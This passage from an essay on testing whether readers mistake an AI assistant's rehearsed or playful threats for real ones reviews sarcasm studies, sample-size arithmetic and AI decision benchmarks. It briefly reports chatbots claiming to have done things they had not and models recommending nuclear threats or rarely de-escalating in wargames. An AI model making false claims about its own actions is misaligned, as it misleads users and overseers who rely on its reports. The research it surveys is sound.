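Readers can mistake a playful or hypothetical message for a serious one, or the reverse. A test that measured only the first error would give a perfect score to readers who dismissed everything as play, including a real ultimatum.

One set of tweets provides figures for both errors. In 2013 Riloff and colleagues collected tweets, some of which their writers had tagged as sarcastic, removed the tags and asked people to judge whether each tweet was sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy later compared these judgements with the original tags for the 1,832 tweets they could still find. Readers had judged 58% of the tagged tweets not sarcastic, but had judged only 26 of the 1,001 untagged tweets, or 3%, sarcastic.

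These rates are rough because some writers used the tag to discuss sarcasm, and some untagged tweets may have been sarcastic. People may also add a tag mainly when their words alone wouldn't reveal the joke, which would make tagged tweets unusually easy to misread. A ministry's labelled rehearsals could be unusually easy to misread for the same reason.

The table gives invented results for an excerpt test. In the last two rows, the readers know that the ministry uses "(R)" for rehearsals.

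| Condition (all figures invented) | Play read as serious | Serious read as play |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 20% | 2% |
| A general notice that staff rehearse threats with AI | 8% | 10% |
| "(R)" on every playful paragraph | 1% | 3% |
| "(R)" added, then lost in a summary | 25% | 2% |

With the general notice, readers raise fewer false alarms but dismiss five times as many real messages. The "(R)" helps readers tell which messages are real. It cuts false alarms to 1% and raises the share of real messages they dismiss by only one percentage point.

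Whether the notice is worth issuing depends on what proportion of the stray texts readers normally receive is play. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and dismissing a serious message counts as 20. If 990 of every 1,000 stray texts are play, the notice reduces the loss from 202 to 99. If only 900 are play, it increases the loss from 220 to 272. The excerpt test can measure the error rates but not the proportion of texts that are play, which the ministry has to estimate from its own records of leaks and forwarded messages.

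The proportion of jokes in the test also affects readers' answers. If half the passages are jokes, readers will soon expect them and spot them more easily than an embassy would. Most of the passages should therefore be serious. Oprea and Magdy's collection had about five sincere tweets for each sarcastic one.

### How many readings are enough

Suppose the ministry tests its "(R)" in n independent trials and nobody misreads a marked rehearsal. If the true chance of a misreading is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small p, that limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

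If 300 trials produce no misreadings, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no misreadings, and a single misreading in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about one in 630. Common errors need far fewer trials, and 400 are enough to measure a rate near 20% to within about four percentage points.

If 100 people each read the same 30 passages, the ministry has 3,000 readings, but they aren't independent, because a passage that confuses one reader will tend to confuse others. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per passage and ρ measures how alike the readings of one passage are. With m = 100 and a made-up ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 readings are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound is about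 1.1% instead of 0.1%. For the same number of added readings, new passages lower the bound more than new readers of the same passages.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem on a larger scale. It put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight language models, five times each, but the questions came from only 151 scenarios. To avoid counting the roughly 380,000 answers as separate pieces of evidence, it averaged them within each scenario before comparing models.

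Even a proven rate of one in 1,000 would apply only to text that had already reached a reader without its frame, and the excerpt test doesn't measure how often the ministry's rehearsals reach readers that way. The test estimates the likelihood of the third step in the argument for concern and gives a hint about the fourth, since readers say what they would do.

### What existing benchmarks can contribute

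The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI produced that nuclear benchmark and an earlier one on foreign policy in general. The earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), has 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team swapped countries in and out of these to make 66,473 questions for seven models. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The team kept part of the dataset private because developers might otherwise train models on it, and a ministry should keep its test passages private for the same reason.

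Both benchmarks record which action a model recommends from a list. Neither measures misreading, because no reader sees the recommendation without its context and judges whether it looks like policy. Payne's comparison of what models announced with what they did also lacks this test.

These benchmarks are still useful for writing test material. In the nuclear benchmark, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A hypothetical question can therefore quite easily produce a threat that someone might leak. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). A ministry that tests its assistant only on invented countries may miss what the assistant writes about real ones.

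The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. One screenshot of a hypothetical answer is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant usually recommends, so the ministry should collect several outputs for each instruction.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found similar instability when models wrote their own advice instead of choosing from a list. They gave five models, all now old, a simulated crisis over Taiwan, collected 20 answers per run and scored how much each pair differed in meaning. On their scale, swapping in synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37, and they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference.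 Every model's answers differed by more than rewording would explain. Rephrasing the question changed the advice even with the models' randomness turned off.

The ministry could use this score to flag summaries and back-translations that have drifted from the original. But the score would probably miss the most important error here, because deleting "in the exercise" from a long paragraph changes very few words.

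The most reusable tool for companies is the checker from *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which detects when a chatbot promises something it has no means of doing, such as "I will remind you tomorrow." When given no tools, four small open-weight models made such promises, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 46% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4%, though it also judged the replies.

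When tested against 400 human labels, the checker caught 92% of the failures, but 31% of the replies it flagged were not failures. Two people using the written definitions agreed almost perfectly. When Tang and colleagues compared the checker's promise detector with an older dataset that defines commitments more broadly, agreement was barely better than chance. A company that asks its testers to look for "promises" without defining the word may get answers it can't interpret.

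The checker doesn't cover jokes or roleplay. It looks for actions the chatbot says it will take later, so it might miss an 80% discount granted on the spot. Companies could find jokes to test among the 304 humorous workplace statements in *Not All Jokes Land* (Shafiei and Saffari, 2025), but the labels show whether each joke is appropriate, not whether anybody would believe it.

| Work | What it measures | What it misses |
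|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, foreign policy | Actions that models recommend | Readers; the full dataset isn't public |
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear | The same, and agreement across repeated runs | Readers; any human answers to compare with |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Differences in meaning between free-text answers | Whether a reader would notice or care |
| Tang and colleagues | Promises that a chatbot can't keep | Jokes, roleplay and threats |
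| Oprea and Magdy | Whether readers recover a writer's sarcasm | Threats, diplomacy and AI-written text |

Some practices from the nuclear benchmark would also help in tests like these, such as shuffling the order of the answers and checking whether the list leaves out something people would want to say. In a rerun of a sample of the benchmark's questions with "none of the above" added, models chose that option in 40 of 136 answers, mostly to combine the listed actions or attach conditions to them. Officials may want to do the same, for example by putting the navy on alert only if the ministry doesn't return a call within the hour. The excerpt test should leave room for such answers.

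### Who should read the passages

The best test readers are serving officials of the neighbouring government, since they are the ones who might order an alert, but they are also the hardest to recruit. Retired officials from that country are easier to find and share much of the same training and language. The ministry must never secretly send test threats through a real channel to see how officials react. A joint exercise, of the kind CSET suggests holding with competitors, would let both governments test each other's texts openly.

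The ministry's own diplomats can help fix unclear questions, but they know its habits too well to stand in for foreign readers. For a company's customer chatbot, the right readers are members of the public, who are easy to recruit online.

Students are convenient test readers, but their responses may be a poor guide to how officials would read the same outputs. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers use human judges, reports that older people find it harder to recognise sarcasm. Nationality matters too. When Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged, they disagreed with the Americans more than people of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

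*The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) has a good design for separating such influences. It compares readers who match the writer in age, gender, country and native language with readers who differ in only one of these traits. A ministry could use the same design to find out whether a neighbour's officials misread its texts because of the language or because of what they expect from that ministry.

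Any reader who knows about the test will be more suspicious than an official at work. The ministry can reduce this suspicion by describing the task as sorting incoming messages by urgency, but can't remove it, so the measured rate at which people take play as serious will probably be too low.

**Models as readers.** Language models could read thousands of excerpts in an afternoon, and some detect irony very well. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on indirect requests. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 beat the human participants on irony. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) reports that closed models get perfect scores on some Slovene tasks involving metaphor, irony and humour.

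A model that scores well on irony may not read threats the way people do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 313 people and 25 models sentences such as "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". They added that nobody had mowed the lawn, and asked whether Paul got the money. People inferred that he didn't in more than 88% of these cases, because they took "if" to mean "only if". Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, mostly followed strict logic, under which the sentence doesn't settle whether Paul got the money.

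The literal answer is logically valid, but a model that gives it is a poor stand-in for a diplomat. People who hear "if you close the strait, we will sink your patrol boats" normally also take it as an assurance that the boats are safe while the strait stays open. A literal reader would miss that assurance and record only the threat.

Another eight models made the opposite error and read every "if" as "only if", even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". In 57% of cases, people understood the pizza to be there whether or not John was hungry. A minister could use the same construction to say, "If you're thinking of closing the strait, our fleet is in the bay," meaning that the fleet is there either way. Morosi and colleagues ran their tests in late 2025, so newer models may do better, but a ministry would have to test them.

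Instructions also affect model readers. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o was worse than people at understanding irony, but matched them when the prompt explained a theory of implied meaning. Embassy staff get no such explanation before they read an email, so a model that does may be a poor stand-in for them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. If a model reacts more calmly to a Japanese version of the patrol-boat line, the cause may be the language it reasons in rather than how the line was translated.

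Models are least suited to predicting what readers would do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports that most models in an eight-country wargame rarely de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios, whereas people in similar games tend to be more cautious. A panel of models might therefore overestimate how often readers would raise an alert.

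A sensible compromise is to have models screen a large number of excerpts, then show people the ones rated most dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the ministry would miss passages that alarm people but get low danger ratings from the models.

### Testing under time pressure

Tests on alert, unhurried readers are a poor guide to how a duty officer will read an output at three in the morning. The experiment in *Impact of Acute Sleep Deprivation on Sarcasm Detection* comes closer to those conditions. Rested and sleep-deprived volunteers read about an event, heard an ambiguous voicemail and decided as fast as they could whether the recipient would think it sarcastic. They had unlimited time to read the background, so that slow readers weren't at a disadvantage.

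A ministry should also limit reading time, because people in a crisis skim. It could randomly assign readers to have either 30 seconds per message or as long as they want. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the error comes from haste.

Readers should also be able to check a message, but doing so should slow them down. For instance, a reader could ask who sent a message and wait two minutes for the reply while other messages pile up. The test would then record how many people misread the message and how many acted on it without asking, as the employee in Hawaii did.

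The test has to vary tension separately from time pressure. In Shrivastava and colleagues' crisis scenario, a ship's weapon misfired and caused casualties, and the other side then either called for calm or demanded more control of the disputed territory. The ministry could similarly give half its readers a calm background and half a tense one, with the same patrol-boat line in each. Comparing the two groups' readings would show whether the "(R)" still works when relations are bad.
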